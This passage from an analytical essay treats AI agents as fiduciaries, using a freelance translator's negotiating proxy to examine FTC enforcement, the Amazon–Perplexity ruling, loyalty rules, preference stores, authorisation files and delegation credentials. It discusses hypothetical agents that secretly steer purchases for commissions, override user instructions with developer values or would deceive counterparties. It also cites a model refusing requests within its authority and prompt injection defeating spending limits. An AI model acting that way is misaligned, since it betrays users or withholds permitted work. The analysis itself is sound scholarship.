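A pledge, such as the GliaNet Fiduciaries Pledge, is easier still for a company to make. Balkin and Zittrain's grand bargain was also voluntary, but it offered companies legal protection in return. A pledge alone offers them only the chance to attract customers who care about loyalty.

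Breaking a pledge is not automatically a breach of contract, because a statement to the public may not be part of any agreement with Ruth. The most plausible enforcer in the United States is the FTC, which can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises itself as its users' fiduciary and then takes secret commissions has arguably deceived them. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite FTC actions from 2024 against several AI companies over claims about what their products could do, including DoNotPay, which had exaggerated the abilities of its "AI lawyer". Acting against false claims about whose side an agent is on seems like a natural next step, but it isn't clear that the FTC will take it.

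If the FTC did enforce such pledges, companies would have a reason to promise nothing or to keep their promises vague. A promise to "put users first", for example, is hard to prove broken. A pledge to accept no payment from anyone but the user is more useful, because a single bank transfer could show that the company had broken it.

### Users and shareholders

Khan and Pozen's objection to information fiduciaries applies to any of these arrangements. A company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes money in ways that hurt its users, as Khan and Pozen argued Facebook does through targeted advertising, it can't put both users and shareholders first. A duty to users would either bring the directors into conflict with shareholders or end up too weak to threaten profits.

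Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that fiduciary duties in healthcare and finance already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This answers the legal part of the objection well, because directors have no right to break the law for their shareholders' benefit, so a statute can determine which duty takes priority.

The commercial part is harder to answer. A standard as open as loyalty leaves many doubtful cases, and a company that profits from disloyalty will interpret every one in its own favour. One remedy, which Aguirre and colleagues favoured, is to change how the company earns money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties in the AI AGENT Act to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees and similar models. A deployer that earns only a subscription fee from Ruth has much less reason to betray her, though it might still save money by giving her negotiation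 to a cheaper model.

So Khan and Pozen's objection is weakest against a statutory duty imposed on a company that only its users pay, and strongest against a pledge by a company that depends on advertising revenue, since its directors can abandon the pledge as soon as it becomes expensive.

### Hidden breaches, small losses and disgorgement

Ruth sees the contract her proxy brought back but not the offers it passed over, so an unnecessarily low rate looks ordinary to her. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits alone would not hold companies to account, because breaches of this kind are invisible to the user by design and usually cost each person little. Ruth's $9,000 loss is unusually large, whereas a shopping agent that steers someone to a slightly worse kettle may cost that person $4.

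These small sums can still add up to a lot for the deployer. Suppose a deployer has a million users and makes $20 a year from each by steering them towards sellers that pay it. It gains $20 million a year, and no user has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

Disgorgement would help here because this remedy makes a wrongdoer give up its gain, regardless of what the victim lost. Ruth would have to prove only that the deployer took $600 it shouldn't have taken, which payment records would help show, and not what rate a loyal proxy would have won, which may be impossible to prove. The deployer couldn't defend itself by showing that 10 cents was a fair price.

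Yet disgorgement doesn't deter a company that expects to get away with it. If the deployer with a million users has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and having to return the $20 million, it loses $2 million on average and keeps $18 million. More generally, if the gain is *G* and the chance of detection is *p*, the company must have to pay more than *G*/*p* when caught for disloyalty to be unprofitable on average. Here that is $200 million, or $200 per user. Treating each affected user as a separate violation, as the AI AGENT Act would, makes a total of that size realistic. Better detection would also reduce the amount needed, to anything above $40 million if the chance of being caught were one in two.

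Disgorgement also requires an identifiable gain. A commission from a publisher is easy to count, but a platform that steers users to its own goods gains through extra sales, which are harder to identify. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss Alexa for Shopping, an agent Amazon introduced in May 2026 that draws on a customer's full shopping history. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. If the agent unfairly favoured the company's products, a court would have to estimate how many sales Amazon would have made anyway.

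Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the government to take a larger role. Among other things, companies would have to report incidents to the FTC in which a consumer agent acted without authority, caused financial damage or departed seriously from its instructions. This should reveal agents that delete people's e-mails or book costly hotels. It seems less likely to reveal quiet steering, which a company may be unable or unwilling to recognise as an incident.

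### Whether a platform may refuse a user's agent

A loyal agent is of little use if a platform can lock it out. The main test of whether platforms can do so is Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly accessing private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to block Comet because AI agents don't look at Amazon's advertising.

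Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. It had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a platform in that case to revoke a third party's access even though users had willingly shared their login details. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that kept Comet's assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

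The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed under either statute, because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that when a user asks for an item, the assistant sends screenshots from her computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The assistant therefore can't operate wholly independently of her.

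On 10 September the court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands and the case has returned to the lower court, so Amazon has no injunction against Comet but could still win the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the decision rests on the facts presented. An agent that ran entirely on its provider's servers and logged in while the user was asleep might be treated differently.

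The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site easy for agents to use. The AI AGENT Act would go further by requiring a working interface and prohibiting changes that unreasonably undermine agents' access. A platform could still refuse agents that were unregistered, were repeatedly involved in fraud, or failed its published security standards. Providers could appeal security-based refusals to the FTC.

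The court's view that the user acts through the assistant resembles the Restatement's view of programs as instruments. The court's view doesn't rule out a fiduciary duty on the company, since a human agent's acts also count as the principal's. But users may like it less when something goes wrong, because a platform could argue that Ruth herself did whatever the proxy did on its site.

The ruling also does not require Comet to be loyal to anyone. Under Warner's bill, an agent would get access to a platform only if its provider accepted duties to the user, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an agent can get access without them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill creates a separate means of access for registered agents and does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. If Congress passed the bill in that form, a provider could try to avoid the duties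 by continuing to access platforms through the user's browser.

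## Turning the duty of loyalty into a specification

Suppose the deployer of Ruth's proxy accepts a duty of loyalty, because a statute requires it or because its own terms promise it. Its engineers still have to decide what the proxy does when a publisher offers the deployer a fee, or when Ruth gives an instruction that would hurt her. Lawyers have answered many such questions for human agents, so an engineer could reasonably start with their list of what a loyal agent may not do.

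### Four prohibitions and a defence

Under section 8.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. The next four sections make this more specific:

- An agent may not acquire a material benefit from a third party through its position (8.02). The deployer's secret $600 breaks this rule whatever rate Ruth got.
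- It may not deal with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one (8.03). This covers self-dealing, as when a deployer that owns a publishing house has Ruth's proxy sign her up with it.
- It may not compete with the principal or assist her competitors while the agency lasts, though it may prepare to compete afterwards (8.04).
- It may not use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's (8.05). Selling publishers a list of translators who are short of work would break this rule.

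The ban on assisting competitors makes most sense for an agent with few clients. A deployer may run proxies for 400 translators who all want the same book, and on a literal reading it assists Ruth's competitors whenever it serves any of the others. If it also runs the publisher's agent, section 8.06 requires it to tell both sides that it represents the other, deal fairly with each and disclose whatever else would reasonably affect their judgment. Ruth's willingness to accept 10 cents a word would affect the publisher's judgment, but disclosing it would betray her confidence. The deployer can avoid that problem by never representing both sides of a deal, but it will still have competing translators as customers, so it needs their consent.

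Informed consent is a defence to all of these breaches, but only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every material fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. She must also consent to a specific transaction, or to a type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line in the terms of service saying that the deployer "may receive compensation from partners" is probably not enough, because it leaves out who pays and how much. A message before signing that names the publisher and the $600 is much more likely to be enough.

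Erickson suggests that an AI system should disclose a conflict of interest when a reasonable person would consider the system compromised, given its owner, finances and political incentives. An assistant whose operator takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose that when a user asks about small-business loans. If the conflict were serious enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why.

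### Sole interest or best interest

It is less obvious whether an agent should be allowed to benefit from a deal that also benefits the principal. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) contrasts two answers. Under the traditional rule in trust law, a trustee must act solely in the beneficiary's interest. If the trustee had a personal interest in a transaction, the beneficiary can have it set aside even if the trustee acted in good faith, paid a fair price and left the trust better off. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule because the court doesn't examine the transaction's merits.

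Langbein would require the trustee to act in the beneficiary's best interest, but not solely in the beneficiary's interest. A conflict of interest would still count against the trustee, who could defend herself by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. He points out that harmless conflicts are everywhere. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 gold crown will profit from fitting it, but the patient may still need it. Langbein also argues that the strict rule dates from two centuries ago, when the courts that oversaw trusts were very bad at establishing facts. Since then, court procedure, record-keeping and duties of disclosure have improved, and corporate law has abandoned the strict rule in favour of regulating conflicts.

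Suppose Ruth's best offer is 13 cents a word. Her proxy then finds a publisher that pays 14 cents and also gives the deployer 2% of the contract. On 300,000 words, Ruth earns $42,000 instead of $39,000, and the deployer gets $840. If the deployer were a trustee under the sole-interest rule, it would have breached its duty, and Ruth could claim the $840. Under Langbein's rule, it could keep the money if it proved that the deal was the best one for her.

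The Restatement's ban on benefits from third parties is close to the sole-interest rule. But American law varies. JD Supra quotes a provision of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act under which an agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest isn't liable solely because she also benefits. Warner's bill takes a similar approach to self-dealing, but its presumption in favour of certified providers reverses Langbein's burden of proof. Kolt raises the possibility of a rebuttable presumption of *dis*loyalty, under which AI agents would have to explain how their actions promote the user's interests.

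Langbein's argument depends on courts being able to find out what happened, but a proxy's records may not show why it chose one publisher over another. The old, strict sole-interest rule therefore suits AI proxies rather well for payments from counterparties, because a breach shows up in the accounts. The rule has greater drawbacks where the overlap of interests is mild. A deployer that learns from Ruth's negotiations how publishers bargain will serve her better next year, and it will also serve its other customers better and make more money. The best-interest rule could allow this, but the sole-interest rule would forbid it without her informed consent.

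### From the client to the training objective

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a six-step procedure for companies that already owe fiduciary duties and want their AI systems to comply. The results of the early steps determine how to carry out the later ones.

The designer begins with the context, because nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes. She sets out the activity's purpose, the roles people have in it and the norms they follow. Ruth's activity is freelance translation, where one norm is that translators keep unpublished manuscripts confidential. The designer also needs to settle the deployer's role. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford, describes three possibilities. The provider may be a fiduciary, a contractor with duties limited to an agreed job, or only a supplier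 of technology, leaving the user with all the risk.

The second step is to identify the principals and rank them if there are several kinds. A user isn't always a principal. In Benthall and Shekman's example, the principals of a medical AI system are the patients, although other people operate it. The system can simply obey its operators, but it owes the patients more than obedience. The designer must also make sure, as far as possible, that what principals consent to is in their interests.

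Next, the designer assesses those interests, but only within the chosen context. She may estimate them from behaviour, stated preferences or measurements of well-being, or take them from a legal standard. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, a trustee serves the beneficiaries by following modern portfolio theory, which allows a focus on risk-adjusted returns.

If there are several principals, the fourth step is to combine their interests. No method is perfect. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any voting rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots lets one voter dictate the result, limits the result to two options or can reward voters for misreporting their preferences. Fiduciary law requires only impartiality, which allows unequal treatment as long as it doesn't come from favouritism or the fiduciary's self-interest. Ruth has a proxy to herself, but the deployer has 400 translators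 and faces the same problem. It would not be impartial if it held back her bid because another translator's business was worth more to it.

The designer aligns the system with the interests she has assessed only at the fifth step, when she also adds any more specific duties of loyalty. The sixth step is care, the level of prudence the context requires. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that treats the time people spend on its service as a sign of what is good for them. A court might call this practice negligent if research had shown the service to be addictive.

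Their main example of care concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a model falls back on when its data say little. Suppose the proxy must judge whether Ruth would take a lower rate in return for steady work. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing Ruth's data = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable her data would be if she would accept with how probable they would be if she wouldn't. If the model has learned from other freelancers that the odds are 4 to 1 in favour, and Ruth's two past contracts have a ratio of 1.1, the result is 4.4 to 1. The proxy is now about 81% confident about Ruth, almost entirely because of what other people do. A careful designer would notice this and have the proxy ask her.

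Benthall and Shekman say that following the procedure may be necessary for compliance but is never sufficient. The procedure's main strength is that developers address whom the system serves before any training.

### A standard, some rules and a formula

For the loyalty step, Benthall and Shekman adopt what the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards call the "loyalty two-step". It consists of a general duty not to design the system in conflict with the principals' best interests, plus specific rules for the context. The rules they list include collecting no more data than necessary, sharing less of it with third parties and avoiding "dark patterns", which are interfaces that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

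A company can follow a specific rule fairly easily and an outsider can enforce it, while the general duty of loyalty covers whatever the rules leave out. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) argues that open legal standards are useful because people can apply a shared understanding of them to situations nobody specified, and it proposes using legal texts and reasoning to help AI systems do the same. This could help a proxy grasp what loyalty generally involves, though a model trained on cases about trustees and stockbrokers might still misjudge a translator's contract.

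An engineer could write the two-step as an optimisation problem. Let *a* be an action the proxy could take and *B*(*a*) the proxy's estimate of how much it would benefit Ruth. The proxy then has to

maximise *B*(*a*) over all the actions it has found,

subject to three conditions: *a* is lawful, *a* is within the authority Ruth gave, and *a* breaks none of the specific rules.

The general duty of loyalty becomes the quantity to maximise, and the specific rules become hard constraints. The table shows how much of the law each part covers.

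| Part of the formula | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit, *B*(*a*) | The general duty to act for the principal's benefit | Whatever the estimate leaves out, and the reasons for acting |
| The actions found | The part of the duty of care that concerns searching properly | A search that skips sellers who don't pay the deployer |
| Lawfulness | The limit on obedience | Unclear law, and lawful harm to other people |
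| Authority | The duty to stay within the principal's mandate | Cases that her instructions don't mention |
| Specific rules | The bans on outside payments, adverse clients and misuse of confidences | Whether her consent was informed, and gains that involve no payment |

Omissions from *B* can do great harm. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an AI system will often set a variable its designers left out to an extreme value. If *B* counts Ruth's fee but not her sleep, the proxy will accept an absurd deadline for an extra half-cent a word. Benthall and Shekman cite a mathematical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that an incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily harmful behaviour.

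The specific rules have to be constraints, because a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. If taking a secret fee lowered the proxy's score by 100 points, the proxy would take it whenever the deal was worth more than 100 points. The disagreement about sole and best interest is also about whether to use a constraint. The sole-interest rule makes "no outside benefit" a constraint, while Langbein's best-interest rule drops it and requires the fiduciary to prove that the choice was good for the beneficiary.

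The formula omits the fiduciary's reasons for acting, which matter if loyalty requires a mind. Galoob and Leib add in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that a loyal fiduciary's commitment must not be too flimsy. This requirement applies even if software never acts for reasons. For example, a deployer may satisfy the formula today only because no publisher has yet offered it enough to rewrite *B*.

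### The $425 offer

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of why following instructions isn't enough. A user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, but pays $450 because the agent's company has a deal with the second seller.

The agent did what the user asked, and it arguably met the three standards AI developers most often train for: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It completed the task efficiently and may have said nothing false. The user got the item for less than her limit and sees no harm, because she doesn't know about the $425 offer. But a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

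To see what went wrong, suppose the seller pays the company $30. Measured against her limit of $500, the user saves $50 at the higher price and $75 at the lower one. If the agent gives the company's dollars a weight *w* relative to the user's, it compares

50 + 30*w* with 75,

and picks the expensive seller whenever *w* is greater than 25/30, or about 0.83. The instruction to spend less than $500 doesn't determine *w*. A duty of loyalty does, by setting it to zero.

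Helpfulness alone doesn't settle whose instructions an agent should follow. A helpful agent would probably have inferred that the user wanted the lowest price if it had no conflicting instructions. But companies that run AI agents commonly add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see, and it might tell the agent to favour certain sellers.

A loyal agent might still pay $450 if, for example, the $425 seller often sent broken goods. In a similar Consumer Reports example about a dishwasher, a loyal agent weighs efficiency and reliability as well as price. The company could also disclose the $30 and pass on $27 of it, so that the user paid $423 in effect and the company kept $3. With her informed consent, that arrangement would satisfy even the strict rule. Without her consent, the company might still be excused under Langbein's rule, but not under the Restatement's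 ban on benefits from third parties.

### When the principal's instructions and interests diverge

Suppose Ruth tells her proxy never to take work from tobacco companies, and one offers her 16 cents a word. Courts and scholars use two models of loyalty, which lead to different decisions here. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions, while under the best-interests model, she uses her own judgment to serve the beneficiary. Benthall and Shekman follow Richards and Hartzog in preferring the best-interests model. They argue that instructions to a complex system are always incomplete, and that the system's design can manipulate people into giving bad ones.

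This argument works well for privacy settings that nobody understands, but it is weak for Ruth and tobacco. Benthall and Shekman mention that under the prudent investor rule, a trustee wouldn't necessarily have to sell investments that a beneficiary objects to on political grounds. A similar "prudent freelancer" rule might have the proxy accept the tobacco job. Ruth would earn more, but the proxy would no longer represent her. *Pernicious Loyalty* also points out that a fiduciary's broad discretion is hard to monitor, which invites her to abuse it. A deployer that earned a commission on tobacco work could defend overriding Ruth as concern for her income.

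The Restatement requires an agent to obey all lawful instructions about its work for the principal, and a proxy should do the same when they are clear. When the principal has left something unsaid, her best interests are a better guide. Suppose Ruth asks for the highest rate and the top bidder is notorious for not paying. Under Kolt's account of agency law, an agent should infer what the principal reasonably wants, and in some circumstances has to ask her. As with the Stanford brief's consent rule, it makes sense to save questions for decisions that are costly or hard to reverse.

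A proxy can also protect Ruth without overruling her. It could warn her that an offer is poor, as Erickson's fiduciary would warn a user about vaping, and then wait an hour before accepting it. The delay resembles one that Benthall and Shekman mention, in which e-mail providers keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by mistake.

#### A principal who changes her mind

A person may give the proxy one instruction in March and the opposite one in October. Some changes of mind reflect new information, but others are predictable. Psychologists have found that people discount the future hyperbolically, so the same delay matters much more to them when it is near than when it is far off.

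Suppose Ruth can take a rush job for $1,000 in October or keep the month free for work that pays $1,300 in November. If she values a payment *t* months away at its amount divided by (1 + 0.5*t*), then in March the rush job is worth 1,000/4.5, or $222, and the November work is worth 1,300/5, or $260. She tells her proxy to keep October free. When October arrives, the rush job is worth $1,000 and the November work only 1,300/1.5, or $867, so she now wants the rush job. With ordinary exponential discounting, each month's delay would reduce a payment's value by the same proportion, so her preference would never reverse.

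The formula needs a single *B*, but here Ruth has a different one each month. Benthall and Shekman report Puaschunder's argument that a fiduciary handling someone's data may have a duty to correct such inconsistencies, and even to be more patient than the principal. They suggest that a system could learn what she values and recommend what a more patient person with the same values would do.

That is reasonable as a recommendation. If the proxy refused the rush job on its own initiative, it would be following Ruth's wishes from March and treating her October decision as a mistake, although she may simply need the money. Under agency law, her current lawful instructions take priority. The proxy should remind her of what she said in March and then do as she asks. If she has already promised her time in October to a publisher, it should first explain the consequences of breaking that promise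 as well.

#### Harm to others and unlawful requests

A proxy designed only to benefit Ruth would lie for her whenever it expected to get away with it. The false certificate in legal translation might well have won her the contract. The formula rules out such a lie only if it is unlawful or breaks a specific rule, so honesty towards counterparties should be one of those rules. This rule can still let the proxy keep quiet about Ruth's empty calendar, but inventing a rival offer would be deceptive and could amount to fraud.

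Riedl and Desai want honesty to include disclosing whom an agent represents. They describe bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell them, which raises prices for diners and leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody comes. With disclosure, a restaurant could turn such bots away and still accept an AI agent booking for a regular customer.

Refusing an unlawful request is not disloyal, because the duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. If Ruth asks the proxy to forge a reference, it can decline and still be a good fiduciary. Harmful but lawful actions are a harder case. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent told to buy a phonograph for under $500. It passes over the cheapest seller for one committed to ending animal cruelty, because its developer trained it to value animal welfare. Nobody earns a commission, but the user pays more to support a cause she didn't choose.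 Riedl and Desai regard this as a failure of loyalty, and would train agents to be loyal except where that means breaking the law.

Their exception seems too narrow, since a proxy could do a lot of damage lawfully, such as by flooding a small publisher with bids it doesn't intend to honour. But the phonograph case shows a danger in adding other people's welfare to *B*, because the proxy would then spend Ruth's money on other people's welfare at a rate the developer chose. Limits on harm work better as published constraints that apply to every customer. Ruth can then see in advance what her proxy will refuse to do, and within those limits it still acts entirely for her.

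### Whose instructions come first

Developers already publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Riedl and Desai discuss the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec of 12 February 2025, a document on how the company's models should behave. They describe the order inconsistently, putting the platform above the developer in one place and below it in another, but both times they put the user after the companies.

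This order is sensible for many products. Riedl and Desai cite an example from the document in which a customer asks a seller's assistant about a competitor's product. The assistant politely declines and offers to talk about the seller's own similar products. The assistant works for the seller, and the customer is a counterparty. Ruth's proxy works for her, so the same answer would be a betrayal if she asked about a better-paying publisher.

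A fiduciary ranks instructions according to whom she represents. Under the Restatement, an agent takes instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates. Ruth hasn't designated the deployer to instruct her proxy about which publishers to prefer, so the proxy has no duty to obey a system prompt on that subject, even though the software may give the prompt priority.

Some instructions from companies are compatible with loyalty. A deployer may tell its proxies not to give tax advice, just as a law firm may decline to handle divorces. Such limits narrow the service without turning it against the customer, provided that she knows about them. A useful test is whether the deployer could show Ruth an instruction without defeating its purpose. "Don't give tax advice" passes, while "prefer publishers that pay us" fails. The test isn't perfect, because a deployer may have good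 reason to keep some fraud checks secret, but the instruction behind the $450 purchase would fail it.

A fiduciary version of the chain of command would therefore put the law and the published limits on harm first, then the limits Ruth has accepted on the service, then her own instructions. The deployer's remaining preferences would come last and could decide only between options equally good for her.

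## How a proxy learns its principal's interests and receives authority

Ranking Ruth's instructions above the deployer's preferences helps her only if the proxy knows what she wants, and she typed in little more than a minimum rate. The proxy has to gather and store her preferences, get authority from her, act on that authority and report back. A wrong guess about her preferences can end up in a signed contract, where it is much harder to correct.

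### Gathering preferences

The proxy can learn Ruth's interests from what she tells it, what she does and what similar people do. It turns this information into statements it can act on, such as "Ruth prefers steady work".

Most online services infer what people want from what they do, which is a poor guide to what they want in the long run. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March, notes that each platform sees only a narrow slice of someone's life and learns mainly from short-term reactions. Suppose Ruth once accepted 8 cents a word as a favour to a friend's small press. A proxy that sees only her invoices might conclude that she usually accepts low rates. It can avoid this mistake if she explains the favour in conversation. People tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box.

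The proxy can also learn Ruth's interests from how she reacts to its suggestions. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) treats accepting, rejecting and ignoring a suggestion as valuable signals, but ignoring one is ambiguous, since Ruth may have disliked it or may have been away. The paper therefore also recommends letting users inspect and override what a system is learning about them.

In one study, a model predicted with 85.1% accuracy what people would let an AI agent do with their data. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. It was 66.9% with no record of a person's earlier decisions, and one to four examples improved it considerably. Participants tended to agree with one another, so part of this accuracy comes from predicting what most people want. The model would presumably do worse where Ruth's preferences are unusual, which is where she most needs its predictions to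 be right.

Even at 94.4% accuracy, about one confident guess in 18 is wrong. The proxy should need more confidence to disclose something than to withhold it, because the publisher can ask again if the proxy wrongly withholds something, but Ruth can't take it back if the proxy wrongly reveals that she has no other work lined up.

Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who receives it. Privacy scholars use "contextual integrity" to mean that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Ruth's bank may need to know about her empty calendar when she applies for a mortgage, but the publisher should not be told. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for separate parts of a person's life, so that a service can reject a request that crosses from one part into another.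 This stops Ruth's proxy from opening the wrong file, but the proxy could still mention the wrong fact in a negotiation it was right to join.

### Storing preferences

If the deployer keeps everything its proxy has learned about Ruth, she has to start again when she moves to another service. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Human Context Protocol (HCP), which would instead put her preferences in a store that she controls and that different AI services can use.

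Stanford HAI describes how such a store would work. To find out when Ruth is free, for example, the proxy would send a request to a policy service, which checks whether she has allowed the proxy to see her calendar preferences. A router then picks out the relevant entries and removes unrelated details, so the proxy learns that October is free but not that Ruth has a hospital appointment in September. A log that nobody can rewrite records who read or changed what, and when.

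Each entry is in ordinary language, with a date, a source and a level of confidence. The design keeps what Ruth has declared separate from what a model has inferred about her. Without that separation, the proxy could permanently record that she likes tight deadlines because she took three rushed jobs in a bad winter. Declared preferences go out of date too. If Ruth turned down legal work in 2024 because she lacked a certificate, and then earned one, the proxy will keep turning it down until someone updates the entry.

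Earlier personal data stores had few users because people had to host them, keep adding data and wait for applications that could use them. Stanford HAI thinks language models make adoption more likely because people can now state and correct their preferences in conversation. This reduces the work for users, but companies still have little reason to share the data they hold about them. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) notes that shared protocols can reach only what an AI application exposes, and that this limit includes its memory of the user. Even with a well-designed HCP store, Ruth could therefore have very little data to put in it.

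She can revoke a service's access to the store at any time, but a service that has already copied her preferences will still have the copy.

### Granting authority

Even if the proxy knows what Ruth wants, it needs authority to sign for her. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a full account of Observable Contractual Loyalty, which pairs the contract between user and provider with an authorisation file called AUTH_PREFS.md.

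The sample file, Loyal Agents' *Agent Authorization & Preferences File v0.1* (2025), is for a shopping agent. The agent may spend up to $500 a day and $2,000 a month, and needs separate authorisation for any purchase above $200. It may not buy gift cards, financial instruments or subscriptions that renew automatically. It can look up payment and delivery details when it needs them, but not the user's contacts or browsing history. It must ask when an instruction is ambiguous, and stop and explain when something looks wrong. If the user revokes an authorisation, the provider must end the agent's access within 60 seconds.

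Even this short file has two conflicting settings. One requires confirmation for every purchase, while the other lets the agent make purchases under $50 at an approved shop and notify the user afterwards. Under the looser setting, the agent could make 40 purchases of $49.99 in four days and use almost the whole monthly limit without once asking the user. A provider could catch such conflicts by testing the file before the agent uses it.

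Ruth would need a different file, since this one excludes business expenses. Dollar limits also fit her work badly, because a promise to keep the autumn free costs no money up front. Her file might require the proxy to ask before committing more than two weeks of her time. Too many restrictions also cause trouble. Greenwood found that a model under such a contract sometimes refused requests within its authority.

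If the limits are only text in a file that the model reads, a prompt injection may cause the model to ignore them. South and colleagues therefore recommend that a booking service store the user's credit card details securely and enforce the spending limit itself, instead of leaving the card details and a budget in the agent's prompt.

### Credentials that a counterparty can check

The publisher, meanwhile, worries that anyone could send it a message claiming to represent Ruth. South and colleagues propose a delegation credential, roughly a signed digital letter of authority. It identifies the agent, the person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do, and it can include details such as the agent's known weaknesses. It could also name the deployer, so the publisher knows which company to contact if something goes wrong.

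A cryptographic signature links the credential to Ruth's digital identity. Her side signs the credential with a secret key, and the publisher's agent checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the credential. A valid credential lets the publisher's agent verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. How reliably the credential identifies Ruth depends on the digital identity it is linked to. A government digital identity is much stronger evidence than an e-mail address, which shows only that somebody controls an inbox.

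The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone connect an app to a calendar without sharing a password. But *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one application. Developers who use OAuth unchanged for agents tend to either let the agent pose as the user or give it a broad, long-lasting key. One remedy is a digital vault that stores the real key and gives the agent only a reference to it. A thief can't use a stolen reference, and Ruth can cancel the reference to cut off the agent's access.

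Delegation gets harder when it has several steps. Suppose Ruth's proxy asks a research agent to find the going rate, and the research agent asks a third agent to search a database. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, would forbid any agent to pass on more authority than it has. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions of the three agents in order, then

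*P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁,

meaning that each set lies within the one before. The proxy could let the research agent read rates without letting it sign contracts, and the third agent couldn't acquire the power to sign either. In practice, according to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the human who granted it.

Credentials also complicate bargaining. The publisher would like proof that the proxy may accept 11 cents a word, but a credential that states Ruth's minimum of 10 cents would show the publisher that it could offer less. She could omit the rate and state only that the proxy may sign translation contracts of up to 300,000 words. The publisher would then have good reason to treat any such contract as authorised, and Ruth would bear the risk of the proxy accepting less than her minimum.

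The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agent identity. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), focused on agents inside companies and set aside external agents from untrusted sources, which is how a publisher would probably classify Ruth's proxy. NIST has since decided to cover consumer agents too (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). In October 2026 it published ten design principles. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

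A valid credential proves that Ruth appointed the proxy but not that it serves her, since a proxy that takes secret fees can hold the same credential as a loyal one.

### Acting and reporting back

The proxy now has Ruth's preferences, her authority and an offer, so it may sign a contract. Changes between her approval and the signature can do a lot of damage. Suppose Ruth approves 13 cents a word with delivery in June, and the publisher's agent then adds a clause that lets the publisher cancel without notice. If the proxy assumes she approved the general goal of making a deal, it may sign anyway. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* give a better rule, under which an approval covers one exact effect in one exact situation, and the system checks the conditions again before acting and keeps a receipt.

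This rule can produce many requests. NIST warned in August against overusing human approvals, and Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* links this overuse to fatigue among the people who give them. If Ruth gets thirty requests a day, she will stop reading them. She would do better to approve routine matters in advance through an authorisation file and save her attention for the final contract.

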